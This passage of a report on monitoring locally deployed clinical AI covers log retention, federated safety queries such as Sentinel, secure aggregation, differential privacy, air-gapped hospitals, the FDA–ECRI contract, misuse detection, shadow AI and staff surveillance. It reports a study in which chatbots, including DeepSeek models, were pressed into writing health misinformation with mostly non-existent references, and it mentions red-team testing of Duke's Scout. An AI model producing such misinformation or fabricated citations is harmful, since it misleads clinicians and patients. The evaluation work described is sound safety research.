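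Six months is too short a retention period for many injuries. A hospital that deleted its logs after six months would have erased the record of the 3 March letter 17 days before the patient's reaction. A missed tumour may go unnoticed for years. The Act requires a period "appropriate to the intended purpose", which is a good argument for keeping a cancer detector's logs much longer.

Data protection law, however, limits how long a hospital can keep personal data. datenschutz notizen's *AI logging under the EU AI Act* points out that logs often contain such data, such as the names of the system's operators. The six-month minimum helps a hospital justify keeping logs for that long, but the hospital needs its own reasons to keep them longer. A reasonable compromise would be to keep compact records for as long as the scans or letters they refer to, delete detailed traces after a year, and suspend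 deletion for any case under investigation.

Norway's health directorate, Helsedirektoratet, advises health organisations to retain and properly manage their AI systems' automatic logs, citing Article 26. It also tells them to adapt their internal incident reporting to cover both clinical and technical problems with AI. Staff and patients can report incidents through a national website, melde.no. A hospital could include the log's event number on its internal incident form, so that an investigator could go straight from a report to the right log record.

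## Combining evidence across hospitals without moving patient records

Even a hospital with complete logs learns only about its own patients, and it may have too few of them to rule out a rare harm. If an AI assistant harms a patient with probability p each time someone uses it, the chance of seeing no harm in n uses is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

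(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

A hospital that uses an assistant 3,000 times without harm can rule out only harm rates above 1 in 1,000. An assistant that harmed one patient in 2,000 would still have a 22% chance of harming no one in those 3,000 uses. If 40 such hospitals combine their results and none has seen any harm, they have 120,000 uses between them and can rule out rates above 1 in 40,000.

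The rule assumes that staff would have noticed every harm. If they noticed only 6%, the share implied by the median for drug reactions, the 120,000 uses would count as 7,200, and the limit would be 1 in 2,400. Three hospitals that checked every case could set a tighter limit.

Hospitals can also detect faults sooner by combining their results. If a fault lowered a bleed detector's sensitivity from 90% to 80% at forty hospitals that each do ten head scans a day, together they could detect the drop in nine days, while one hospital alone would need almost a year.

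Many hospitals that run AI locally do so to keep their records in-house. A federated query lets them combine evidence without copying those records into one database. Each hospital receives the same analysis, runs it on its own data and returns only a summary.

### A federated query, step by step

If several hospitals use the same bleed detector and want to know how many bleeds its latest release misses, they first have to agree on definitions. They could count a bleed whenever the final radiology report confirms one, and a miss whenever the detector marked that scan as clear. They also have to store the release number, the detector's result and the diagnosis in the same format, so that one program can find them at every site. A hospital that already logs every run of the detector has most of this data.

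A coordinating centre then writes the program, tests it on synthetic patient records and sends it to the hospitals with a digital signature. The signature proves who signed the program and that nobody has altered it since. Hospital staff read the code before running it to check that it opens only the tables it needs and writes only the agreed summary. Small hospitals may have nobody who can do this, so several might share a reviewer.

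The program runs on the hospital's computer and produces a short table of totals. Before the table leaves the hospital, staff withhold small counts, because a count of one can reveal a diagnosis to anyone who knows that a neighbour had a scan that month. The US agency that runs Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, hides counts from 1 to 10 in the data it releases.

Finally, the centre merges the tables. With three hospitals, the complete results might look like this:

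| Hospital | Bleeds | Missed | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 4 | 20% |
| B | 200 | 16 | 8% |
| C | 80 | 10 | 12.5% |
| Total | 300 | 30 | 10% |

The centre has to add up the counts before dividing. Averaging the three percentages would give 13.5%, because hospital A's 20 patients would get as much weight as hospital B's 200.

Withholding small counts does more damage. Under the Medicare rule, hospitals A and C would each report only that they had missed between 1 and 10 bleeds. The centre would know only that the total was between 18 and 36, so the true share could be from 6% to 12%. Rare harms produce small counts at almost every hospital, so this safeguard hides the events the query is meant to find.

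### Sentinel, the FDA's network for drugs

For more than a decade, the FDA has used federated queries to study drugs. A 2007 law required it to build a safety system with data on at least 100 million patients, and the agency created Sentinel, a network of health insurers and care providers. According to an FDA report on access to the network, each data partner keeps its own billing and health records.

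*A Query Workflow Design to Perform Automatable Distributed Regression Analysis* describes a network whose 18 partners all convert their records to one format, called a common data model. A central team checks the converted data and writes the programs. For *Use of Antidiabetic drugs during pregnancy among U.S. women with Livebirth deliveries*, a study from Sentinel's pilot phase, 15 partners ran the same tool and returned summaries for the central team to merge. By July 2014, the pilot's database covered more than 178 million people.

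Research on Medicare patients aged 65 or over had found that rivaroxaban, a drug that prevents blood clots, had a worse balance of benefit and harm than similar drugs. A more recent study, *Stroke and Bleeding Risks With Non–Vitamin K Oral Anticoagulants* (Bradley, Simon and colleagues, 2026), examined whether the same was true of younger patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes. It used data from four national insurers and one state's Medicaid programme, which covers people on low incomes.

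| | Rivaroxaban | Apixaban |
|---|---|---|
| New users, after weighting | 57,965 | 96,013 |
| Hospital stays for gastrointestinal bleeding | 191 | 174 |
| Bleeds per 1,000 patient-years | 10.0 | 5.4 |
| Strokes caused by clots, per 1,000 patient-years | 4.1 | 3.9 |

Patients on rivaroxaban had 1.92 times the rate of gastrointestinal bleeding of patients on apixaban, with a 95% range of 1.54 to 2.39, and about the same rate of stroke. More of the apixaban group had kidney failure at the start (8.3% against 4.6%), so Bradley and colleagues weighted the patients to make the two groups similar. Doctors may still have chosen between the drugs for reasons that don't appear in insurance data.

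The study found about three bleeds per 1,000 new users of rivaroxaban and two per 1,000 new users of apixaban. No single hospital would have noticed this, because a hospital that saw three bleeds in one group and two in the other would rightly attribute the difference to chance.

Sentinel has occasionally influenced regulation. FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Reauthorization* (2025), the minutes of a December 2025 meeting between the agency and drug companies, lists 784 analyses completed since 2016. The analyses contributed to 12 changes in product labelling, 4 public safety communications and 1 withdrawal, among other results. These numbers understate the network's value, because an analysis that finds no problem can also be useful.

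Its slowness would be a problem for AI. The rivaroxaban study covered prescriptions up to February 2022, the team ran its queries between December 2022 and August 2023, and the results appeared in April 2026. A hospital could replace a language model several times in those four years. A more basic problem is that an insurance claim for a head scan in Sentinel's data doesn't normally name the software that read it, so a similar network for AI would have to query hospitals' own logs.

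### The FDA's plan to centralise

The FDA now intends to abandon the federated design. The next version, Sentinel 3.0, will hold all the data on one platform, according to the minutes of a meeting two weeks earlier, also titled FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Reauthorization* (2025). FDA staff will analyse the data directly and need less help from outside experts. The agency also wants more clinical detail, such as laboratory results and the text of patients' notes.

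In March 2026, the FDA described a possible arrangement in its *Sentinel 3.0_2026 Updated Market Research*. One contractor would act as a data broker. It would buy or license records from many suppliers, remove patients' identities and deliver the data to a government platform. The notice was market research and led to no award. The existing network has continued under a temporary contract with Harvard Pilgrim Health Care. That contract could run until September 2027, and HigherGov (2026), a database of government contracts, values it at up to $31.7 million.

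The plan is a fair warning that federated work makes follow-up slow. Researchers who can see the records can investigate an odd result the same afternoon, whereas in a federated network they have to write another query and wait for every site. But a central platform requires suppliers to release their records, so a hospital that runs AI locally because it won't release patient data couldn't take part. For those hospitals, the older, federated Sentinel remains the better model.

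### When the hospitals' patients differ

Adding up totals can mislead if the hospitals treat different kinds of patients. If the new release of the bleed detector went mainly to trauma centres, where bleeds tend to be large and easy to see, it could appear better than the old one even if it wasn't. Researchers usually correct for this with regression, which estimates the effect of the release while holding other recorded characteristics constant.

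Regression doesn't always need individual records. For a linear model, which suits outcomes such as the minutes until a radiologist opens a scan, the estimate is

β = (Σ XᵢᵀXᵢ)⁻¹ × (Σ Xᵢᵀyᵢ)

Here Xᵢ is hospital i's table of patient characteristics and yᵢ is its list of outcomes. Each hospital calculates the two products from its own data and sends them to the centre. Both products are sums over all the hospital's patients. The centre adds up each product across hospitals and gets exactly the answer it would have got from the combined records.

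A yes-or-no outcome, such as whether the detector missed a bleed, needs a logistic model, which can't be fitted from a single set of sums. The centre sends the hospitals a first estimate, they return sums based on it, and the centre uses those sums to improve the estimate. This repeats until the estimate stops changing. Sentinel researchers built software for this in which file transfer can be manual, partly automated or fully automated. *Distributed Regression Analysis Application in Large Distributed Data Networks* lists human error, incompatible software versions and firewalls among the things that can stop such a system or bias its results.

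### Sending the model to the data

Researchers can also use a federated network to test an AI model on patients its developers have never seen. MedPerf is an open framework for this purpose. The organisers of a test register three kinds of software package, called containers: one prepares the hospital's data, one holds the model and one calculates the scores. The hospital runs the containers on its own computers, so the patient data stay there. *Multi-center Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* (2026) notes that such a test also needs administrative approval.

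The 2022 Federated Tumor Segmentation Challenge used MedPerf to test 41 models at 32 institutions on six continents. The models outlined brain tumours on MRI scans. They performed well on average, but some did badly on particular institutions' scans. The average alone would have hidden those failures, so organisers also need to look at each site's scores.

A model in a fresh container may differ from the system that clinicians use. A container brings its own software libraries, which can change a model's output, as PyTorch did in Canada. A MedPerf test could therefore give a good score to a model whose live installation is faulty. To monitor the live system, the hospital could leave out the model container and have the scoring container read the outputs already logged.

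MedPerf also leaves much of the work on definitions to the organisers of each test, who write a data-preparation container for that test alone. *Multi-center Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* gives MedPerf only partial credit for converting hospitals' data to a common format. Preparing data separately for each test may be acceptable for a one-off competition, but a programme that checks dozens of products every quarter would need a common format it could keep using.

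### Adding counts that nobody can see

Secure aggregation lets the centre learn a total without learning any hospital's own count. Each pair of hospitals agrees on a secret random number. One adds it to its count and the other subtracts it, so the random numbers cancel when the centre adds everything up.

Suppose hospitals A, B and C have 2, 1 and 3 missed bleeds. A and B share the number 417, A and C share 58, and B and C share 260. They keep only three digits, so they add 1,000 to any negative result.

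| Hospital | Missed bleeds | Calculation | What it sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 + 417 + 58 | 477 |
| B | 1 | 1 − 417 + 260 = −156 | 844 |
| C | 3 | 3 − 58 − 260 = −315 | 685 |

The three messages add up to 2,006. The centre keeps the last three digits, 006, and has the correct total of 6. It can learn nothing about hospital A's count from 477 alone, because the random numbers could have turned any count into 477. Real systems use much larger numbers and generate new ones for every query.

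Secure aggregation removes the need to withhold each hospital's small counts, since nobody outside the hospital sees them. If 40 hospitals have 60 missed bleeds between them, each has 1.5 on average. The centre might receive no usable counts under the Medicare rule, but secure aggregation would give it the exact total.

The method fails if one hospital drops out after the others have sent their numbers. Without C, the centre would add 477 and 844 and get 321, which is meaningless. In practical versions, each hospital gives the others encrypted pieces of its secret keys in advance. If enough hospitals remain, they can work out the missing random numbers together.

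### Protecting patients from the total itself

An exact total can still expose a patient. Someone could ask how many bleeds the detector missed among all patients, and then ask again, excluding a man born on a certain date in a certain town. If the answers are 60 and 59, the detector missed that man's bleed.

Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to the answer. It requires that for any two sets of records that differ by one patient, and for any group of possible answers S,

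P(answer from the first set is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(answer from the second set is in S)

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. At ε = 0.5, e^ε is about 1.65, so one patient's presence can make any answer at most 1.65 times as likely. A smaller ε protects patients better but needs more noise.

The noise added to a count usually comes from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetric with a sharp peak at zero. Its scale equals the largest change one patient can make to the count, divided by ε. If each patient counts once and ε is 0.5, the scale is 1/0.5 = 2. The standard deviation is √2 times the scale, or about 2.8, and 95% of draws lie between −6 and 6.

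The error in the total depends heavily on where the hospitals add this noise. If each of the 40 hospitals adds noise to its own count before sending it, the noise in the total has a standard deviation of √40 × 2.8, or about 18. If they compute the total securely and add noise once, the standard deviation stays at 2.8.

Suppose the true total is 60 missed bleeds, and a detector working normally would be expected to miss 40. The standard deviation from chance alone would be about 6.3, so the exact total would be 3.2 standard deviations above the expected 40.

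| Method | Standard deviation of the noise | Where the reported total would usually fall | Excess, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact total | 0 | 60 | 3.2 |
| One draw added to a secure total | 2.8 | 54 to 66 | 2.9 |
| A draw added by each hospital | 18 | 25 to 95 | 1.1 |

With one draw of random noise, the centre would still have good evidence of a fault, but with 40 separate draws the excess would look like chance. Separate draws do let each hospital add noise before it sends its count, so it doesn't have to trust anyone else with the exact number.

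If the centre adds the single Laplace draw, it sees the exact total first. The hospitals can avoid this by each adding a small random amount, chosen so that the sum of the 40 amounts has the same distribution as one Laplace draw.

The noise has to be larger if a patient can be counted more than once. If the query counts scans, and one patient can have up to five, the noise has to be five times as large. If it counts patients, someone who visits two of the hospitals can still change the total by two, so the noise has to double. The hospitals can fairly easily count patients instead of scans, but it is much harder for them to identify shared patients without exchanging names.

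### Repeated queries

Noise offers little protection if someone can ask the same question repeatedly. The average of 100 answers, each with fresh noise, has a standard deviation of 0.28, so rounding it to the nearest whole number would usually give the true count. The simplest defence is to store the first answer and give it to everyone who asks that question.

The privacy loss from different queries about the same patients also adds up. Ten queries at ε = 0.5 give a combined ε of up to 5, so one patient's presence could make some set of answers 148 times as likely. A network therefore needs a privacy budget, which is a limit on the total ε for any patient.

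With a privacy budget of ε = 2 a year, the hospitals could run four queries at ε = 0.5 each. Weekly queries would each have an ε of about 0.04 and noise with a standard deviation of 37, which would make a total of 60 nearly useless. The hospitals can query more often on the same budget by counting only new patients each time, because a query uses up the budget only of people whose records it could include. This works as long as most patients don't come back.

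### Hospitals with no network connection

An air-gapped hospital can take part if staff carry the files. A technician downloads the signed program on an ordinary computer, checks the signature, scans the file for malware and copies it to a new disc. The isolated server checks the signature again before running the program. The program then prints a one-page table, which two staff members read and approve. Someone then types the numbers into a connected computer or mails the page.

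The signature proves who signed the program but not that the program is harmless, so the hospital still needs to review the code. The hospital should also run the program first on a copy of the data, where the program can't alter the live system.

Carrying files takes time. If the hospital moves them only on Fridays, a program that arrives on a Monday goes in that Friday and its result comes out the following Friday, 11 days after the program arrived. A connected hospital might answer the same day. An 11-day delay is tolerable for a quarterly count but not for an urgent question about a release that may be dropping allergies from discharge letters.

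Regression with several rounds is much slower. Each round sends code or a new estimate into the isolated hospital and brings a result out. At one transfer a week, in or out, six rounds take 11 weeks, and every other hospital has to wait. The isolated hospital can instead fit the model to its own patients and send one estimate with its standard error in a single trip. The centre then combines the hospitals' estimates, weighting each by 1 divided by its squared standard error. A hospital with only two or three missed bleeds can't produce a useful estimate this way.

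Late results also create a privacy problem. If the centre publishes an exact total for 39 hospitals in March and adds the air-gapped one in April, anyone can subtract the first total from the second and learn that hospital's count. The centre should either wait until several late hospitals have reported and add their counts in a single update, or add random noise to both totals.

Hospitals can use secure aggregation with paper reports if they load a year's supply of secret keys in advance. But a typing error in a masked number can turn a total of 60 into 760, and nobody can spot the error by looking at the masked number. A barcode or check digit would catch most such errors.

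### What can make the combined answer wrong

The hospitals may not be counting the same thing. One might take bleeds from radiology reports, while another uses billing codes and leaves out small bleeds that didn't affect treatment. A detector would probably look better at the second hospital, because small bleeds are easier to miss. Even common data formats differ. *Common data models and data standards for tabular health data* compares four, including Sentinel's, and notes that each was designed with a particular research question in mind, which for Sentinel was the rapid detection of harm from drugs. Hospitals monitoring AI together would have to agree on an additional table for model versions and outputs, then test each site's conversion to the shared format on a few cases with known answers.

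Combining counts from different software versions can hide a fault, as it can in voluntary reports. Suppose 40 hospitals each see 30 bleeds a month, and the detector normally misses 10% of them. Four of the hospitals install a faulty release that misses 20%. Across all 40 hospitals, the detector now misses 132 bleeds a month instead of 120, which is well within ordinary variation (z = 1.2). If the query separates the releases, the faulty one shows 24 misses instead of 12, a difference that chance would rarely produce (z = 3.7). The program should therefore group results by model fingerprint and settings, not by product name.

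Secure aggregation makes this kind of sorting harder because the centre never sees each hospital's counts and so can't regroup them later. The hospitals have to choose the groups before they run the query. The centre still won't see a fault caused by one hospital's new scanner, but that hospital can find it by comparing its own miss rate with the published overall rate.

Participating hospitals are unlikely to be typical. According to 24x7, a magazine about medical equipment, the American Hospital Association warned the FDA that rural hospitals and those serving many poor patients may lack the money and equipment for AI monitoring. If 40 well-staffed teaching hospitals see no harm in 120,000 uses, the limit of 1 in 40,000 applies to hospitals like them. A small hospital with older scanners and no radiologist at night could have a much higher rate of harm. The centre should publish how many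 of a product's users took part and what kinds of hospital they were. This requires a list of installations, which only the manufacturer may have and which nobody has for an open-weight model.

A hospital might also send a wrong number. Someone could type the number of uses into the box for missed bleeds, or a manager could report zero to avoid questions. If the centre can see each hospital's count, it can easily spot that a report of 3,000 missed bleeds is wrong. Under secure aggregation, it would see only that the total was far too high, not which hospital caused the error, and it couldn't detect a false zero. Cryptographic checks can prove that a hidden count lies within an allowed range, which would exclude absurdly large counts but not false zeros.

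An audit can catch a hospital that has falsely reported zero. An inspector visits a few hospitals chosen at random, reruns the signed query on each stored log and compares the result with what the hospital sent. If the hospital has deposited the log's latest hash with an outside body, the inspector can also check whether anyone has since changed earlier entries. If 4 of the 40 hospitals send false results, visiting 5 gives a 43% chance of including at least one of them, and visiting 10 gives a 70% chance. Random selection also gives hospitals a reason to report honestly, because they don't know whether they will be chosen.

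### The FDA's contract with ECRI

The FDA has begun to fund monitoring of AI devices across several hospitals. On 3 December 2026, the patient safety organisation ECRI (2026) announced that the agency had awarded it a contract to monitor how AI devices perform in real use. ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, had described the work at a conference in November. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that Schabacker was looking for American hospitals to help build the method. The article does not give a timetable, the contract value or the names of participating hospitals.

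The project will set up a Clinical AI Advisory Group of hospitals, which will provide 12 months of data from actual use, according to 康's *FDA 授權 AI 醫材突破 1,600 款 攜手 ECRI 建立醫院監控系統追蹤實測成效* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of American trade coverage. ECRI will also test selected devices in its laboratory. A public website will display the results for regulators, manufacturers and hospitals. Recruitment will continue until March 2027, according to Yesil's *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (2026). Results from a full year of data are therefore unlikely before 2028 unless some hospitals start early or supply older records.

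Combining laboratory tests with hospital data is promising because the tests can show whether a device has a fault and the data can show how often the fault matters. Collecting data on routine use also makes it possible to calculate error rates, which goes beyond the channel for reporting AI errors that ECRI opened in August. But a group of volunteer hospitals will use only some of the more than 1,600 AI devices that the FDA has authorised.

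康's account doesn't specify whether "data from actual use" means patient records, records without names or totals that each hospital calculates. Yesil describes monitoring "in real time", which would require a live connection. If ECRI asks for either a connection or individual records, the dashboards will exclude hospitals that let no patient data out, whose devices the manufacturers can't monitor either. If it accepts a reviewed table of totals every quarter, even an air-gapped hospital could join. ECRI is still recruiting, so hospitals can ask for that option before they sign.

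## Detecting misuse and unapproved uses

An accurate model can still harm patients if staff use it on the wrong people or for the wrong task. Arnett reports in the trade magazine 24x7 that ECRI ranked misuse of AI chatbots as the top health technology hazard for 2026. Misuse takes several forms, and each shows up in a different place.

| Kind of misuse | Example | Where it might show |
|---|---|---|
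| Honest use outside the approved purpose | A tool for adults reads a child's scan | The patient's age |
| Gradual extension to new tasks | Staff start asking a record-search tool for diagnoses | The mix of requests over several months |
| Unapproved changes to the model or its instructions | A department rewrites the assistant's standing instructions | The model fingerprint, the saved settings, or prompts that staff reuse |
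| Deliberate abuse | A receptionist asks for a summary of a neighbour's record, or a doctor exaggerates a note to justify a bigger bill | Access records, or bills that the patient's record doesn't support |

### Who watches a local model

A company that hosts a model for many customers can look for abuse across all of them. If twenty clinics start sending near-identical requests for exaggerated insurance claims, the company can spot the pattern and close the accounts. It is much less likely to notice honest mistakes, because it doesn't know what each customer has approved.

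*Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes Scout, a tool at Duke University's hospitals that uses hosted GPT models to search and summarise patient records. When Duke's security testers tried to make Scout break its rules, Microsoft's security software raised alerts. A hospital that runs a model on its own server has no such monitoring unless it installs similar software and appoints someone to read the alerts.

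A model's own refusals are a poor substitute for monitoring misuse. In *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards*, Yang, Tian and colleagues (2026) asked two DeepSeek models and five versions of OpenAI's models to each write 50 false or misleading health claims with supporting references, and tried up to four times if a model refused. DeepSeek-R1 complied in 49 cases and DeepSeek-V3 in all 50. Even the most resistant model, a version of GPT-4o in Microsoft's Copilot, complied in 35. More than half of the 600 references the models supplied did not exist.

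Few clinicians want to write health misinformation, but the result suggests that a hospital can't rely on these models to refuse improper requests. The researchers tested early-2025 versions through public websites, so the exact figures may not apply to a current model on a hospital's server. GPT models also refused more often in Copilot than in ChatGPT, probably because Copilot adds its own checks on requests and answers. A hospital that downloads only a model's parameters doesn't get such checks and has to add them.

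### An adult tool and a child's scan

A guide from the Royal College of Radiologists describes a busy emergency department where an AI tool moved abnormal CT head scans to the top of the on-call radiologist's list. The guide calls the case both a "hypothetical illustration" and an "anonymised clinical example", so it is unclear how closely the case follows real events.

The tool was only for adults, but children's scans went to the same list. One child had bleeding in the skull, and the tool didn't move the scan up the list. The radiographer who took the scan noticed the abnormality but didn't alert anyone, assuming the tool would. The radiologist found the bleed later in the shift, several hours after the scan.

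A rule based on the patient's age could have prevented the delay. Scan files normally include the patient's date of birth, so software can compare it with the approved age range before the model runs. The rule also has to handle excluded patients safely, because only stopping the tool from reading children's scans would have left this child's scan where it was on the list. The department in the example kept the tool for adults and changed its system to put every child's head CT at the top of the list.

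An age rule fails if the date of birth is wrong, and it can't catch an adult who is unsuitable for another reason, such as recent brain surgery. The hospital may not know which ages to allow. The College cites a study in which suitability for children was unclear for 41% of devices, and it advises hospitals to get written confirmation from the vendor. Although the example is partly invented, the American College of Radiology warned in 2022 of an AI tool that had failed to detect a bleed in a child's head.

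### How a tool spreads to new tasks

Hospitals can set similar rules on types of request, such as blocking questions about doses in a tool meant for letters. These rules work less well than age limits because staff can phrase the same request in many different ways. Staff also find uses that the rule writers didn't anticipate.

*Uses of generative AI by non-clinician staff at an academic medical center* (Black, Haberkorn and colleagues, 2026) analysed 30,503 conversations with a secure chatbot at Stanford's children's hospital. About 98% came from non-clinicians, and more than half were about writing emails and documents. But 5.9% contained medical questions, including a request for possible diagnoses for a patient on three epilepsy drugs. Some of these questions may have come from the few clinicians who used the chatbot, or from staff who deal with insurers.

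Scout isn't meant to diagnose or recommend treatment. Over 11 months, 2,635 users gave it 80,465 tasks, and 14.7% of these were requests to evaluate or work something out. That category includes recommendations and risk assessments, but also simple calculations, so the share outside Scout's purpose is unknown. For another 3.1%, the task's purpose was unclear from the prompt.

Extending a tool in this way can be dangerous because a model that is good at one task may be much worse at another. In Yang and colleagues' study, DeepSeek-R1 answered 97.7% of questions correctly when it only had to extract facts from a record, but it gave a fully correct diagnosis for 64% of patients. Many of its other answers were partly right. A doctor who has learned to trust the model for looking things up could easily trust its diagnoses too much.

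Users can also change how a tool works without modifying the model. Duke lets them save prompts for reuse, and by August 2026 they had run 752 saved prompts 15,322 times. Only two of these prompts had passed the review for use across the health system. The rest stayed with individuals or small groups, as Duke's rules allow. A prompt for up to about five users must score above 85% for accuracy, completeness and relevance on at least five patients, and one for up to about 20 users needs at least 30 evaluated runs.

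Another 26.5% of tasks reused the same text on several patients, though no one had saved it in Scout's library. If one of these unofficial templates is faulty, it can repeat its error on every patient. When clinicians tested a prompt for discharge summaries, the model sometimes added up doses wrongly. Duke banned dose calculations in that prompt and later in Scout's standing instructions, which also cover prompts that users keep elsewhere. A hospital can find unofficial templates by searching its log for identical text, but a check of the model's fingerprint would not detect them.

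### Finding snooping and false billing

Access records are the best place to look for snooping. Software can compare the person who asked with the patient whose record the assistant opened, and flag cases where no appointment, ward or referral connects them, or where they share a surname or address. An AI assistant makes snooping quicker because one question can replace half an hour of reading. It can also hide who was snooping if it opens records under its own account and the access record doesn't name the person who asked.

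These checks produce false alarms when staff cover for colleagues or see emergency patients. They miss people who use a borrowed login or have a genuine reason to open the record, and most people in a position to bill falsely have such a reason. To find inflated bills, an auditor has to compare each bill with the rest of the record. If a note describes a long and complex visit but the patient was in the building for eight minutes, something is wrong.

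### Reading prompts

A clinician who reads a sample of prompts can recognise a risky new use that no rule anticipated, but reading at random is inefficient. If one prompt in 1,000 is improper, a clinician who reads 100 a week has only about a 10% chance of seeing one that week.

Sorting the prompts first makes improper ones easier to find. If all the improper prompts were among the 14.7% that ask for an evaluation, reading 100 of those would raise the chance of finding at least one to 49%. Stanford's main hospital sorts requests to ChatEHR, its record assistant, in roughly this way. Shah, Ambers and colleagues (2026) explain in *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* that software groups the requests by task, and that clinicians checked the grouping on 100 of them. The team also runs an automated check for unsupported statements in summaries from a 10% sample of sessions.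 They estimated that summaries contained an average of 0.73 invented statements and 1.60 that contradicted the record.

A second model can screen every prompt locally. Suppose staff write 10,000 prompts a week and ten are improper. A screening model that catches 90% of improper prompts and wrongly flags 2% of the others would flag 9 real cases and about 200 harmless ones, so someone would have to read about 209 prompts instead of 10,000. Duke and the children's hospital used OpenAI's models to classify their prompts, but an air-gapped hospital would need an open-weight model for this too. Black and colleagues also suggest automatic alerts for unusual trends, such as a jump in clinical questions from a non-clinical department, though a use that spreads slowly might never trigger one.

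Neither a person nor a model can detect snooping from the text alone. A patient's doctor could routinely ask for a summary of the patient's last admission, but the same request from a curious neighbour would be a serious breach. Staff at the children's hospital also asked for letters explaining why a treatment was medically necessary, and the request would look the same if the letter's claims were false.

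Colleagues know things that logs don't record, such as who shares a password or which department signs the AI's drafts without reading them. A confidential reporting channel can reveal these problems if someone sorts the reports quickly. Duke added a reporting form to Scout because its informal channels couldn't keep up as use grew. But staff are unlikely to report a practice that everyone around them considers normal.

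### AI tools the hospital never approved

These checks cover only systems that the hospital runs. Wolters Kluwer (2026), which sells clinical software, surveyed more than 500 American health workers in December 2025, and 17% admitted using unauthorised AI tools at work. The market research firm EMARKETER reports that about one in ten respondents had used one for direct patient care. The true shares may be higher, since some people won't admit to breaking a rule.

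Departments bypass approval too. In a survey by the security company Imprivata, nearly three-quarters of health organisations deployed AI tools without formal IT approval at least sometimes, according to Gliadkovskaya (2026) in *Most health systems deploy AI tools without formal IT approval*. Brinsa (2026), in *Hospital AI Agents Are Logging In as Doctors*, reports that the survey covered 250 American health-care leaders. Imprivata has a commercial interest in the problem, and "at least sometimes" could include organisations that bypassed approval only once.

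Brinsa also describes an incident involving an unapproved tool in which no one intended harm. In September 2024, an AI note-taker joined an online meeting at an Ontario hospital through the personal calendar of a doctor who had left 15 months earlier. It transcribed a discussion of seven patients and emailed the transcript to 65 people, 12 of whom no longer worked there. Reviewing the prompts in the hospital's own AI system would not have detected this, but removing former staff from meeting invitations would have prevented it.

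*Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care* (Petersson, Irgang and colleagues, 2026) analysed written answers collected in December 2023 and January 2024 from 357 Swedish doctors who already used AI. Those who described unapproved tools mostly used ChatGPT through personal accounts on their own devices, for example to get a second opinion on a rare condition or to put a radiology report into plain language for a patient. Some had programmed their own tools. The study can't show how common unapproved use is, because it included only doctors who used AI.

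A doctor who pastes a patient's notes into a chatbot on a personal phone defeats the purpose of local deployment, and the hospital's logs don't record it. Blocking chatbot websites on the hospital network doesn't affect a phone with its own connection. Anonymous surveys are probably the best way to estimate how often this happens, and they can also show what the approved tool lacks.

### Is it surveillance?

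A junior doctor who asks an assistant for a common dose reveals a gap in their knowledge. If the head of department might read the question, the doctor may use a personal phone instead, and the hospital would then lose both the data and the chance to notice a wrong answer.

Many staff already feel watched. *AI is making hospital nursing professionals feel watched* (Diaz, 2026) describes a survey in which 65% of hospital nursing professionals reported behavioural tracking, a much broader category than prompt review. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Why some nurses see AI as workplace 'surveillance'*, a speaker quoted by the union National Nurses United objected that management software uses data about nurses to make bad decisions on staffing and patient care.

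The evidence that monitoring drives staff to personal devices is indirect. Petersson and colleagues argue that restrictions may increase unapproved use, and Yeh and colleagues found that limits on writing prompts led staff to do that work in personal documents outside the hospital's oversight. But both papers concern restrictions on what staff may do, not monitoring of what they write. Among clinicians in the Wolters Kluwer survey who had used unapproved tools, 45% gave a faster workflow as their main reason and 24% better functionality.

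Duke's experience suggests that logging by itself doesn't deter most people. Every Scout user had to acknowledge that the hospital logs their use for safety monitoring, and 1,768 people started using it in the first 29 days after the full launch. Nobody knows how many others stayed away because of the logging, or how users would react if a colleague regularly read their prompts.

Hospitals can make the review less intrusive by reading a prompt only when it meets a specific trigger, such as a child's record in an adult tool. Such triggers miss uses that nobody foresaw, so the hospital would still need to read a small random sample of prompts, without names. Duke's analysis shows that this is possible, since its classifier received the text of each prompt but not the patient's chart, the answer or the user's identity. Software should remove any names typed into the prompts before the review.

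A promise not to use prompts in discipline would make it safer for clinicians to ask honest questions, but it can't cover snooping or fraud. The hospital could have clinicians review prompts for safety and a privacy officer investigate suspicious access. The clinicians wouldn't see names and couldn't pass what they read to managers, while the privacy officer would use named records. The hospital would have to write down the few exceptions to its promise before the review began, because staff won't trust a promise that managers can reinterpret later.

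Staff should also help write these rules. Rader and Brownstein (2026), in *Shadow AI and the Limits of Institutional Agility*, argue that hospitals need to approve useful tools faster and involve clinicians and patients openly, because doctors "quietly route around governance" that is slow or that they don't trust. Some American nurses have negotiated a right to know when their hospital introduces AI, but the speaker in Becker's said hospitals don't always tell them. A hospital could make its promises easier to check by publishing every three months how many prompts reviewers read, what changed as a result, and how often anyone asked for a name.

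## An incident-reporting regime for local deployments

A hospital that finds a fault in its AI software needs somewhere to report it, and other hospitals that use the same software need to be warned. If the software sends no data back to its maker, people have to make the reports and send the warnings. Existing laws cover some of this, and proposals published in 2025 and 2026 would cover more.

*The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)* is guidance from the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and CHAI, a coalition that develops advice on health AI. It asks hospitals to send voluntary reports, without identifying themselves publicly, to an independent organisation that shares the lessons. *AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026) sets out what a hospital should do internally. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026)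 proposes fields for an AI incident report. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a voluntary federal reporting hub for AI in every industry. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) makes the broadest comparison, covering reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, rail and nuclear power.

The last column of this table lists untested inferences about what unconnected hospitals would still need.

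| Part | Existing law | Published proposal | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of installations | British providers keep inventories of imaging software | An inventory in every hospital (Joyce and colleagues) | One register for all hospitals |
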